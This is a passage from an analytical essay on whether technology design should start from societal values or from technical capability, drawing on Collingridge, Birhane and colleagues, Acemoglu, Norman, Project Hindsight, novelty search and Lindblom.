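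Croy objects that ignorance undermines this remedy too. Reversibility costs money, and how much is worth paying for depends on how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Paying for flexibility may also hinder work on urgent problems, such as finding a cure for AIDS.

Croy argues that developers don't have to choose between knowing nothing about a technology's effects and learning about them too late. An electric car was a new technology in 1990, but decades of experience with cars made its effects much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. When developers know very little, Croy recommends that they pursue a varied set of designs, including some that are easy to reverse, and narrow the set as they learn. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests reducing this ignorance by studying early on which futures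 a technology might bring and which rules people living in them would accept.

Croy's answer is convincing, and it limits the timing argument. Early specification works best against harms that people can already name, such as a loss of privacy. A specification can best guard against harms nobody has thought of by requiring that people be able to undo the decision.

### Every design already favours some values

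Friedman and Nissenbaum's work on bias suggests that even engineers who want only to improve "performance" favour some people and purposes when they decide what to measure. Capability-first development therefore also starts from values, even if nobody has stated them. When the company with the camera chip asked for "the best product we can build on it", its managers presumably meant the most profitable one. On this argument, if designers can't avoid favouring some values, they should choose them openly so that other people can object.

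In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) looked for the values behind influential AI research. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They recorded every property that a paper presented as desirable and how the paper justified its project.

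| What the papers contained | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance presented as desirable | 96% |
| Generalization presented as desirable | 89% |
| Efficiency presented as desirable | 84% |
| Novelty presented as desirable | 77% |
| No mention of a societal need | 68% |
| A societal need, with no explanation of the link to the research | 17% |
| A societal need, with some explanation of the link | 11% |
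| A societal need, with a rigorous explanation of the link | 4% |
| No mention of possible negative effects | 98% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Over the same decade, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent.

Researchers have since used automatic methods to study more papers. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, analysed 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 and found a similar emphasis, with abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressing performance, generalizability and novelty. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, classified the main research question of nearly 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. About 12 per cent of the questions dealt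 with a societal concern, and the emphasis on such concerns showed no clear trend over time. The share was 8 per cent for teams of only computer scientists and engineers, and 35 per cent for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars.

These figures don't show whether the field has changed since Birhane and colleagues' study. A paper can mention a societal need in its introduction and still have a purely technical research question, so the 12 per cent measures something narrower than the 32 per cent of papers that mentioned a need. Birhane and colleagues also found that automatic annotation missed values that authors expressed subtly. The counts show that researchers seldom state a societal reason for their work, but a paper that never mentions patients may still help them.

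Other critics have examined the goal of the whole field. Many AI developers aim for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a poor guiding goal because pursuing it worsens six "traps". One is bad science, which vague goals encourage because nobody can refute a claim about an undefined concept. The other five have more to do with how people choose goals.

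They call one trap the "illusion of consensus". People use the term AGI as if they agreed on its meaning, but OpenAI has publicly defined it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied it to $100 billion in profits. Another trap, "presuming value-neutrality", is treating intelligence as a purely technical quantity. Intelligence, like health, involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. "General" can mean that a system handles many tasks, many kinds of data or tasks it has never seen, and each meaning suits a different purpose.

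A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit of its own. For example, researchers compete for the top score on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and reputation, even when the scores poorly predict how well a system works in practice. "Normalized exclusion" means that the people whom AI affects, and experts from other disciplines, have little say in its goals. The pursuit of AGI makes this exclusion worse because it requires computing power that few organisations outside large companies can afford.

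As an alternative, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider group of people choose them. They would spread computing resources over a range of approaches. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

Defenders of AGI can answer that the goal only needs a better definition. Some researchers have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of driving automation, which would make disagreements explicit and link each level to particular risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps, but they reply that people value AGI as a goal largely because it offers a unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" will keep attracting hype, however carefully researchers define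 them, and that people who pursue AGI tend to lose sight of human needs.

The reply is only partly successful. "Benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as AGI, and people who agree on the phrase could disagree about almost everything it requires. The recommendation to set specific goals is stronger, because outsiders can check whether developers have met them. Rowson (2026), in *AGI*, offers a more direct challenge by asking which of the world's major problems result from a lack of general intelligence. He allows that medical problems might, but blames most of the others on things like greed and perverse incentives. Even if he is right about the causes, a more capable system might still help solve some of these problems.

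A deeper objection to the whole argument from neutrality is that some values may be too general to be worth debating before the work begins. Making an algorithm faster favours speed, but speed is useful to hospitals and spammers alike. Birhane and colleagues disagree, arguing that researchers define values such as performance and efficiency in ways that mostly benefit people who already have power. This conclusion depends on their interpretation of what the papers' authors took for granted, so it is more open to dispute than their counts.

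Stating values can also become a formality. Markus and colleagues cite studies of the impact statements that AI conferences have asked for. Researchers often skipped them or wrote very little, and many described the benefits of their work but avoided discussing its risks. A defender of value-first specification can fairly reply that these researchers wrote their statements after choosing their projects, too late to affect the choice. But a defender who says this concedes that being open about values does little good unless a stated value can rule a project out.

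### Markets can lead innovation in the wrong direction

Some economists argue that even a well-informed market may develop the wrong technologies. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies choose which technologies to develop mainly by the profit they expect.
2. Profit leaves out much of what a technology does for, or to, people other than the company.
3. Researchers build on earlier research, so a technology with a head start attracts further work.
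4. Public policy can change which technologies are profitable to develop.

The first three premises imply that a market can stay on a path that is worse for society than another it could have taken. The fourth is that governments can do something about it.

A company that chooses the most profitable project may pass over the one that benefits society most, because a project's value to society is its profit plus its net effect on everyone else, including customers. Suppose a sleep tracker would earn the company 5 million euros and benefit others by 1 million. A fall alarm would earn it 2 million and benefit others by 6 million, mostly because residents who get help sooner spend less time in hospital. The company would build the tracker, worth 6 million in total, although the alarm would be worth 8 million.

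The economist Daron Acemoglu has developed this argument in several works. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous modelled an economy in which scientists can improve either a clean or a dirty technology. If the dirty one starts ahead, improving it pays better, so scientists keep working on it and its lead grows. A tax on pollution and a subsidy for clean research can together reverse this. If the clean technology is a good enough substitute for the dirty one, the government can withdraw its support once the clean one has caught up. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu estimated that markets may substantially distort the direction of innovation in energy, health care and industrial automation, though he called the evidence suggestive.

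Researchers can drift in a similar way even when they aren't seeking profit. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, argues that AI researchers tend to choose problems for which they already have data and benchmarks. In environmental work, many use satellite images, while soil health gets little attention because it is harder to observe. She cites a review of 792 articles on AI and the United Nations' development goals, which found that very few combined advanced AI with deep knowledge of sustainability.

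Public funding doesn't automatically correct the drift. Genus and Stirling argue that officials in the European Union's innovation programmes typically begin with technologies already under development and then point to societal problems these might solve, and much less often start with a problem and ask which technology would suit it. Although these officials spend public money in the name of societal goals, they reason more like the company with the camera chip than like the council.

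The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason to distrust such steering. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is local knowledge that no central authority can collect. Hayek distinguished a *taxis*, an order that somebody designs for a purpose, such as a company's organisation chart, from a *cosmos*, an order that emerges from many people's actions without a designer, such as a language or a market. Anyone who tries to redesign a *cosmos* will cause effects they did not foresee.

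Mökander (2021), in *On the Limits of Design*, argues that a designer who wants AI to serve society depends on other people's knowledge and can't reliably predict how they will respond. He adds that even if designers knew everything, people may never agree on the society they want because their interests conflict.

Self-driving cars show how a well-meant design can backfire. Pérez-Ortiz cites estimates that automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by an average of 21 per cent. But people travel more when travel is easier, and self-driving cars also drive around empty. When researchers include these effects, along with manufacturing and infrastructure, a self-driving electric car may cause about 8 per cent more greenhouse gas emissions than an ordinary electric one. Each vehicle could meet its specification while the problem got worse, as with the efficient light bulbs.

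Mökander nevertheless rejects the conclusion that governments should leave technology alone. People can often tell that one option is better than another even when they can't foresee every consequence. He recommends introducing a design gradually, watching how people respond, involving those it affects, and leaving room for unplanned discoveries. Collingridge reached a similar position from a different starting point. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge's approach counts against "picking winners" and against subsidies for favoured technologies.

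The best reply to Hayek is that a society can set a goal without dictating the means. Engineers can still choose which engine to build under a pollution tax, and suppliers can meet the goal of "help within an hour" with a wrist alarm or a camera. Engineers and neighbours can therefore still use what they know. The tax also supplies information that market prices leave out, because a factory's customers don't pay for the smoke that other people breathe.

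Hayek's objection still has some force. A government that sets a pollution tax needs at least a rough estimate of the harm, and companies that stand to gain will try to influence the estimate. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide, but nobody has a comparable measure for dignity or a sense of community. The case for steering is therefore strongest where the harm is large and officials can measure it reasonably well.

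### Which claim each argument supports

If the timing argument succeeds, it shows that people should consider values before a technology becomes hard to change, but not necessarily before they choose the technology. A company could start with its camera chip, examine privacy in the first week and still have time to leave out the parts that transmit images. The argument therefore supports the weak claim, that values are a check on designs chosen for other reasons, as long as the check comes early. It supports the moderate claim, that values set the direction and feasibility shapes the means, only when the choice of technology is itself hard to reverse.

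If the neutrality argument is sound, designers owe other people an account of the values they favour. A company can give an honest account and still start the design from its chip, so for a single product this argument also supports only the weak claim. It gives some support to the moderate claim when applied to the guiding goal of a whole research field, because that goal influences which technologies anyone can later check.

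The direction argument is the best support for the moderate claim, because a reviewer can improve the sleep tracker but can't approve a fall alarm that nobody developed. If the argument is right, governments and research funders should sometimes use societal goals to influence which technologies people develop. It is less useful to a design team inside a company, which can't change what the market rewards.

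None of these arguments supports the strong claim that values alone determine the specification. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible counts against it, because designers can't follow that advice without knowing what they can build and how hard it would be to undo.

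## Must capability come before benefit?

A critic can agree that markets sometimes develop the wrong technologies and still think that value-first specification puts things in the wrong order. However humane the town council's brief, an alarm that can't detect a fall will help nobody. The critic's argument runs as follows:

1. A system that doesn't work benefits nobody.
2. Nobody can foresee most of the uses of a new capability.
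3. A general capability serves many goals at once.
4. Engineers should therefore build capability first and look for uses afterwards.

The premises are true or nearly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A finished system needs the capability to deliver the benefit, and value-first designers accept this, since the council also wants an alarm that works. The dispute is over when to choose the goal. A team that develops a capability before choosing a goal may find that the goal doesn't require it.

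The critic needs at least four more premises:

- A lack of capability is what holds the benefit back.
- Engineers who work without a societal goal develop capabilities at least as useful as those of engineers who have one.
- Once a capability exists, somebody will turn it into a benefit for the people who need it.
- Choosing the goal later costs little.

Each of these premises holds in some cases and fails in others. If a town has reliable wrist alarms but nobody to answer them at night, a better sensor won't bring help to someone who falls. If a sleep tracker earns more than a fall alarm, the company with the camera chip may never use it to make a fall alarm. Collingridge's examples of technologies that became hard to change give us reason to doubt that choosing late is always easy. The premise about engineers who work without a goal is the hardest to judge without evidence, which designers,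 historians and computer scientists have all gathered.

### Norman's case for technology first

Don Norman helped to found user-centred design, so he surprised many designers with *Technology First, Needs Last* (2010), a column for the magazine *Interactions*. In it he argued that design research, the study of what a product's intended customers do, want and need, is very good for improving existing products but "essentially useless" for breakthroughs.

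His examples include the aeroplane, the car, the telephone, television, the computer, the internet and text messaging. In every case, he argues, a new technology came first. Inventors then made things with it, often just because they could, and the need developed over the following decades. People lived without flush toilets for thousands of years but now consider them essential.

The phonograph is his best example of an unforeseen use. Edison started a company within months of inventing it and announced that he had created the paperless office. A competitor, Emile Berliner, saw that the machine was better suited to playing recorded music. Berliner's company succeeded, and Edison's several attempts all failed. A committee that had fixed the phonograph's purpose at the start would probably have chosen office dictation too.

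A technology's later uses may be hard to foresee but not random. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016) treats innovations as combinations of components, and reports that the components' relative usefulness changes over time in a statistically regular way. Some have little benefit early on but become valuable once a firm has others to combine them with. The paper advises firms to track how possible new components combine with existing ones instead of relying on intuition and luck. A planner might therefore have good reason to develop a technology without knowing its eventual use.

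A more serious weakness of Norman's list is that it contains only successes. He puts the failure rate of breakthrough innovations at 90 to 95 per cent and mentions credible estimates as high as 97. To find out whether it is better to start from technology, we would have to compare the success rates of technology-led and goal-led attempts. Suppose inventors make 1,000 attempts that start from a technology, of which 5 per cent succeed, and 20 that start from a goal, of which 25 per cent succeed. Fifty of the 55 breakthroughs will then have started from a technology, even though a goal-led attempt was five times as likely to work. These numbers are invented, and the true success rate of goal-led attempts could be worse than 5 per cent, but Norman's list is compatible with either possibility.

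He could reply that the rate hardly matters, because a few great successes make up for many failures. This is reasonable for gadgets, whose failures mainly cost their investors money, but much less so for a nuclear power station.

Norman's argument is also about design research, which is narrower than value-first specification. Design research is one way to find out what customers need, but a government or an army can set a goal without it. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, because it wanted artillery tables calculated faster. The computer belongs on Norman's list because nobody began by studying users, but its builders were working towards a goal the Army had set.

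Finally, Norman counts an invention as a success if people adopt it, whether or not it improves their lives. He expects the technologists' grand ideas to have implications that are "complex, overwhelming, and just plain horrid", and jokes that this will keep designers in work. Some of his experience suggests that capability isn't enough even for adoption. While he was at Apple, the company developed an early digital camera and the Newton, a pen-based handheld computer. Both failed, although he considers them excellent concepts that were ahead of their time. The Macintosh nearly failed too, until Adobe's PostScript software and Canon's cheap laser printers saved it.

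### Climbing the hill or finding a higher one

Norman later worked with Roberto Verganti, a scholar of innovation management who had reached similar conclusions. In *Incremental and Radical Innovation*, Norman and Verganti (2014) explain the limits of user-centred design by comparing it to climbing a hill blindfolded. Each point on the ground is a possible design, and its height is the quality of the product. Designers who repeatedly test a prototype with users and change it a little are like a climber who feels the ground in every direction and steps to the highest spot. She will reach the top of her hill but cannot tell whether another hill is higher.

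Norman and Verganti compare incremental innovation, or "doing better what we already do", to climbing the same hill, and radical innovation, or "doing what we did not do before", to moving to another. The first version of a radical product is often worse than the old product at its best, because it is expensive, limited and hard to use. They consider both kinds of innovation necessary, since incremental work then has to realise the new product's potential.

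They add that designers can reach another hill through a new meaning as well as a new technology. A new meaning is a change in what people take a product to be for, and Norman's slogan left it out. In the 2000s the makers of games consoles all knew about cheap motion sensors. Sony and Microsoft ignored the sensors because their research showed that expert players wanted more sophisticated virtual worlds. Nintendo wanted games for everyone, including people who had never thought of themselves as players. Its Wii console had inferior processors and fairly poor graphics, but a player could serve a tennis ball by swinging an arm, and the console drew in whole families.

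The medical example is closer to value-first specification. Patients had to lie still for a long time in a CT scanner, and many found the experience frightening. Other manufacturers tried to shorten the scan with a more powerful source and more sensitive detectors, which meant a higher dose of radiation. Philips left the equipment as it was and changed the hospital surroundings before, during and after the scan to make patients calmer. Its designers began with what the procedure should be like for the patient, then worked for years with experts from distant fields to achieve it.

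Norman and Verganti report that they looked for a radical innovation that had come from user-centred design, among cases they knew or had read about, and couldn't find one. This is weaker evidence than a systematic sample. They also grant that inventors usually have some need in mind, though it may be imaginary. An inventor with a need in mind is not following a purely capability-first approach.

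The hill metaphor doesn't specify who decides what counts as height. The company with the camera chip would measure quality by sales and the council by how soon residents get help, so the same designs would form two different landscapes. Reaching a distant hill may well require a new technology, but people need a value to judge whether that hill is higher. Norman and Verganti suggest that teams develop several prototypes at once from different starting points, to improve the odds of finding a better hill. The council could do this under its brief, but the company's brief requires every prototype to use its chip.

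### Tracing innovations back to their origins

An author can support almost any view of innovation by choosing the right examples. In the 1960s, American officials tried to avoid this problem by tracing finished technologies back to the research behind them.

The Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight to find out what its research spending had produced. Teams of engineers and scientists compared 20 military systems, including the Minuteman missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft, with their predecessors. They identified the new ideas that explained each improvement and traced each idea to an "event", meaning its first appearance and the work that tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report, covers 710 events. For about 61 per cent of them, the objective was to meet a specific system requirement. More than 85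 per cent of the technological events took place after a group working on an application had defined the problem. According to a 1967 summary in *Science*, only 0.3 per cent of events came from undirected science.

The funding figures support the same conclusion. Between 1946 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If all research had been equally likely to prove useful, roughly 40 per cent of the ideas should have come from the other funders, but only about 5 per cent did. Researchers who worked for the eventual user supplied nearly all the ideas, though this may be partly because defence engineers were more familiar with defence research.

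Officials approved the Lance missile after hearing assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but about 41 per cent of the events behind the missile took place after development had begun. Engineers discovered what they couldn't yet do by trying to meet a requirement, as they must when lawmakers set a target beyond existing technology.

*Where does innovation come from?* (Pirtle and Moore, 2019) recounts that the National Science Foundation and the White House's science office expressed concern about a draft of the first report, which concluded that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the systems. In the published version, the corresponding passage stated that scientific research had contributed most when it was "oriented".

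The National Science Foundation then commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Researchers traced the origins of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials for computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique in chemistry. They classed about 70 per cent of the events they identified as "non-mission" research, done for knowledge without special regard for its application. The history they traced for ferrites, for example, ran from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the early 1950s, when computer makers first used the materials.

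Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight covered only work done since the Second World War, at most about 20 years before the systems it studied. In TRACES, non-mission (undirected) research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Pirtle and Moore report that 70 per cent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. A 20-year limit would therefore have excluded most of the undirected research but kept most of the directed research. The final Hindsight report gives a similar reason for caution, since directed basic research reached military systems after about nine years but some undirected research took 20 years or more.

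The time limit explains only part of the difference. Applying a 20-year limit to the TRACES figures lowers the share of non-mission research from 70 per cent to between 41 and 53 per cent, depending on how many of the other events were late-stage development. That is still far above 0.3 per cent.

The choice of innovations explains some of the rest. Hindsight's teams counted only what was new since the previous model, so they left out any physics that two generations of missile shared. The TRACES researchers chose inventions that were new in themselves and stopped counting when each was introduced, which left out all later improvements. They also had more freedom to decide what counted as non-mission research. Each team worked for a sponsor with an interest in the answer.

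Pirtle and Moore defend the 20-year limit for established systems. If older research had been important to these systems, the number of events should have grown towards that limit, but it declined sharply. They conclude that the two studies are complementary. In their view, a wholly new technology is likely to draw heavily on undirected science, while improvements to an existing one come mainly from engineering directed at a known problem.

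Neither study is good at weighing one event against another. Hindsight attributed only a handful of events to basic science, but Pirtle and Moore point out that one of them was the transistor. A simple count gives the transistor the same weight as a better seal on a torpedo.

#### Heart and lung medicine

In 1966 President Johnson said it was time to "zero in on the targets" and apply what researchers already knew. Scientists answered him and Project Hindsight with stories of undirected research that had saved lives. The physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps wanted better evidence than either side had. In *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974), they complain that the scientists had chosen their own examples.

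To remedy this, they asked physicians and surgeons to name the clinical advances since 1945 that had done most for patients with heart and lung disease. Open-heart surgery came first on almost every list. They then worked backwards to find what somebody had to learn before each step was possible, and found that surgeons had needed 25 bodies of knowledge, from blood typing to anaesthesia. For instance, surgeons needed a machine to do the work of the heart and lungs during an operation. The surgeon John Gibbon began to build one in 1934, when pure heparin became available to keep blood from clotting. Researchers had discovered heparin in a basic study of how blood clots. The machine also needed safe supplies of blood. Karl Landsteiner had made those possible by discovering blood groups, but he was working on problems in immunology and had no plan to improve transfusions.

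*Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* cites a 1976 study by Comroe and Dripps, which found that 41 per cent of the key articles behind the ten leading advances had no clinical aim when the researchers did the work, and 62 per cent described basic research.

The same article, which criticises animal research, lists objections to the study. By some estimates, about half of the questionnaires went to basic scientists. The study's list of advances omitted the discovery that smoking damages the heart and lungs, which the future editor of the *British Medical Journal* considered the most important advance for most doctors in the field. *Basic research and health* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) analysed the papers behind five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies and classed only 2 to 21 per cent of the research as basic.

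| Study | What the researchers traced | Share of undirected or basic research |
|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | Improvements in 20 military systems | 0.3% of events came from undirected science |
| TRACES | Five new civilian technologies | About 70% of events were non-mission research |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten advances in heart and lung medicine | 41% of key articles had no clinical aim; 62% were basic research |
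| Grant and colleagues | Five advances in newborn intensive care | 2–21% of research was basic |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because "undirected", "non-mission" and "basic" mean different things. All four studies also start from successes, a weakness they share with Norman's list. Studies that start from the science and look forward get less favourable results. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, in which researchers had promised a major clinical use. By 2003, 27 of the resulting technologies had been tested in a randomised trial, five were in licensed use, and one was in wide use.

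Twenty years may again be too short. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* cites a study that traced a new cancer drug to 433 publications over 46 years and a cystic fibrosis drug to 355 over 47 years.

The tracing studies give good reason to reject a rule that every researcher must serve a stated societal goal, since Landsteiner would have failed such a test. But they lend less support to capability-first development than its defenders may hope, because an undirected scientist wants to understand how something works, while a capability-first engineer wants a system to do more and has usually chosen which system. Landsteiner's work is therefore not a precedent for the company with the camera chip.

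### Basic research with a use in mind

Both sides in the dispute over Hindsight tended to treat curiosity and usefulness as opposing aims, so that research could move towards one only by moving away from the other. Donald Stokes, the political scientist who had examined Bush's model of science, rejected this view. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he asked separately whether a researcher is seeking fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind.

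The physicist Niels Bohr sought to understand the atom without a practical use in mind. Edison wanted useful devices and had little interest in the deeper science. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and use, and he helped found microbiology while working on practical problems such as spoiled drinks and infectious disease. Stokes called work like Pasteur's "use-inspired basic research".

The tracing studies contain evidence of such research, although they weren't designed to find it. Of Comroe and Dripps's key articles, 62 per cent described basic research and only 41 per cent lacked a clinical aim, so at least 21 per cent described basic research with a clinical aim. Hindsight's final report singles out four groups of scientific events on which many weapons depended: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any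 particular weapon, but the people who guided it were acutely aware of the problems design engineers faced.

A value-first funder can use the same arrangement, choosing a field because of a societal value and letting scientists choose the questions. For example, a health ministry that wants fewer older people to be injured in falls could pay physiologists to find out why balance declines with age, without specifying a device or expecting one within three years.

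Starting from societal goals wouldn't produce every discovery that medicine needs. Wilhelm Röntgen was studying a problem in physics when he discovered X-rays, and no health ministry would have thought to fund his work. A society should therefore fund some research that serves no stated goal, and it can do so while still choosing a goal before choosing a product.

### Searching without a goal

Some computer scientists think that aiming at an ambitious goal can make it harder to reach. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using a program that imitates evolution to develop controllers for a simulated robot that had to reach a certain point in a maze. The program tried many controllers, kept the best, varied them slightly and repeated the process.

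The two main versions of the experiment differed in what "best" meant. In one, the program favoured controllers that brought the robot closest to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, it disregarded the goal and favoured controllers that brought the robot somewhere earlier robots hadn't ended up. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends near the goal, and the only open route first led away from it. In that maze, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the search that aimed at the goal.

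A robot in a dead end next to the goal scores high for closeness, and any small change that takes it back out lowers the score, so the program keeps it there. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once a few robots have visited it. It then favors controllers that reach new corridors, and they have to steer better to get further.

The same thing can happen in research when the steps towards a goal don't resemble it. A funder in 1900 who wanted heart surgery and supported only work that looked like progress towards it would have turned down Landsteiner's research on blood groups. Norman and Verganti's blindfolded climber has the same difficulty as the robot in the dead end.

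Other features of the experiment don't carry over to technology so easily. A simulated robot can try thousands of routes at almost no cost and without hurting anyone. The maze was also closed, so robots looking for new places eventually ran out of places other than the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall and let robots wander indefinitely, novelty search lost most of its advantage. The space of possible technologies is also unbounded. And the researchers had a goal throughout, which they used to recognise when a robot had succeeded.

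People can use a goal to score every step or to judge what they have found. The maze is evidence against scoring every step in a deceptive problem. A council that paid its supplier for each small reduction in a wrist alarm's error rate might never discover that a pressure-sensitive floor works better. If it instead paid whoever got help to residents within an hour, it would keep its goal and leave inventors free to try different approaches. Patience is still necessary, because some of those attempts will produce nothing for years.

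### General-purpose AI

Some of the most ambitious supporters of capability-first development work in AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, has said its plan is to "solve intelligence" and then use that to solve everything else. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience that the company had no idea how it might earn revenue. Once it had built a generally intelligent system, the company would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". Hassabis's plan leaves the choice of uses until after the technology exists, and Altman was willing to let the system make part of that choice.

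Developers of general-purpose AI have better grounds than most inventors for building a capability before deciding what it is for. A posture-recognising camera chip has perhaps a dozen uses, whereas people use a single AI model to translate letters, write software and summarise medical records. In 2026 general-purpose models proved mathematical results that specialists had sought for decades. Developers who started from a list of societal goals would probably not have arrived at these models, and building a separate system for each goal would have cost far more. Design teams that list what AI can do and then look for problems to apply it to are also assuming, on a smaller scale, that useful applications will follow from capability.

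Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however. A mathematician who wants a proof gets what she wants as soon as the proof exists, a computer can often check it, and very little else in the world has to change. But a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor sees it, trusts it and has a treatment to offer.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes this gap as part of a sequence. Finance pays for infrastructure such as data centres, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability makes productivity possible but does not guarantee it. Whether productivity follows depends on how organisations redesign work, what new tasks people take on and who controls access to the technology. Herrera offers a framework without data to test it, but it identifies the premise that a capability-first developer most needs to defend,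 which is that somebody will turn the capability into a benefit.

So far, measured productivity has grown modestly while AI models have improved very quickly. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu, the economist who argued that markets can distort the direction of innovation, predicted a small gain from AI. He estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He reasoned that a technology can't raise national output much if it affects a limited share of tasks and makes each only somewhat cheaper. He relied on studies of what earlier models could do, so the figure may well be too low.

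Defenders of capability-first development reply that adoption takes time. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a classic paper by the economic historian Paul David, compares the spread of computers with that of electric power. Power stations began to supply electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. If AI follows a similar course, weak productivity figures a few years after capable models arrive are not evidence that the benefits won't come.

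The reply is a good one, and it means that productivity statistics can't settle the question quickly. They are a poor proxy for benefit anyway, since they leave out clean air and most unpaid care. But the reply also implies that capability was not the only thing missing. For some forty years, factory owners had access to electric power but no good idea of what to do with it. In 1890, people who couldn't build a better motor could still have contributed something useful by describing a better factory.

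How much this matters for AI depends on the use. When a benefit depends on a missing capability, as it did for the mathematicians, developers can reasonably extend the capability first and set the goals later, but extending a capability that already exists may add very little. An AI model that can tell a fall from a nap would solve the council's technical problem, but the council would still have to find someone to answer the alarm at night.

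## Can values be settled before anyone knows what is possible?

The town council asked for help within an hour, and for privacy at home, before it had seen any devices. Some critics would object that the council couldn't yet have known what it wanted. How much privacy a resident should give up depends on what she gets in return, and she can't know that until she sees what alarms engineers can build. If these critics are right, people using value-first specification have to settle their goals when they are least able to judge them.

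### Choosing ends and means together

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave this objection its best-known form in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He contrasted two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, officials clarify their values, then look for the means that serve those values best, taking every important factor into account. In the "branch" method, they compare a few policies that differ a little from the present one, and choose values and policy together. Lindblom thought that officials with complex problems nearly always use the branch method, whatever the textbooks recommend, and are right to do so.

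His main argument is about trade-offs. Suppose two fall alarms are alike except that one gives residents slightly more privacy and the other brings help ten minutes sooner. To choose between them, a councillor only has to decide whether that much privacy is worth ten minutes, not how privacy and speed rank in general. Her answer might change if residents had very little privacy left. People can also agree on a policy without sharing a purpose. One councillor may favour a wrist alarm because it spares residents hours of pain, another because it saves the hospital money. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* compares the two methods and gives this kind of agreement as the branch method's usual test of a good policy.

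According to the comparison, the method also leads officials to neglect important outcomes, alternative policies and affected values. A council that considered only small changes to existing alarms might never think of a rota of neighbours.

The philosopher John Dewey rejected the sharp division between ends and means. As van de Poel and Kudina (2022) explain in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Dewey held that every end is provisional and is also a means to something further, so he preferred to speak of "ends in view". He thought nobody could judge whether an end was desirable without considering what it would take to reach it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used a comic tale by Charles Lamb to show that enjoying a result doesn't make it worth what was done to get it. In the tale, people discover roast pork when a house with pigs in it burns down, and then burn down a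 house whenever they want more.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that even the problem may be impossible to state in advance. They called social problems such as poverty and crime "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as finding a checkmate in chess. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because every way of stating it assumes some idea of the solution. If the problem with falls is that help comes late, the town needs alarms. If the problem is slippery bathrooms, it needs handrails. If the problem is that so many older people live alone, it may need different housing. The council's brief assumed the first statement, so it excluded handrails.

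Software engineers met the same difficulty. Many believed that a team should finish its specification before anyone wrote code. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) gave two reasons why this is impossible. First, the available technology may force a change in the specification. For example, a programmer who stores a stack of items in an array, a block of memory with a fixed size, may have to limit how many items the stack can hold. Second, programmers may see an improvement that the technology makes easy. A programmer who adds a search command to a text editor may reuse an existing routine that also handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any character, and wild cards then become part of the specification although nobody had asked for them.

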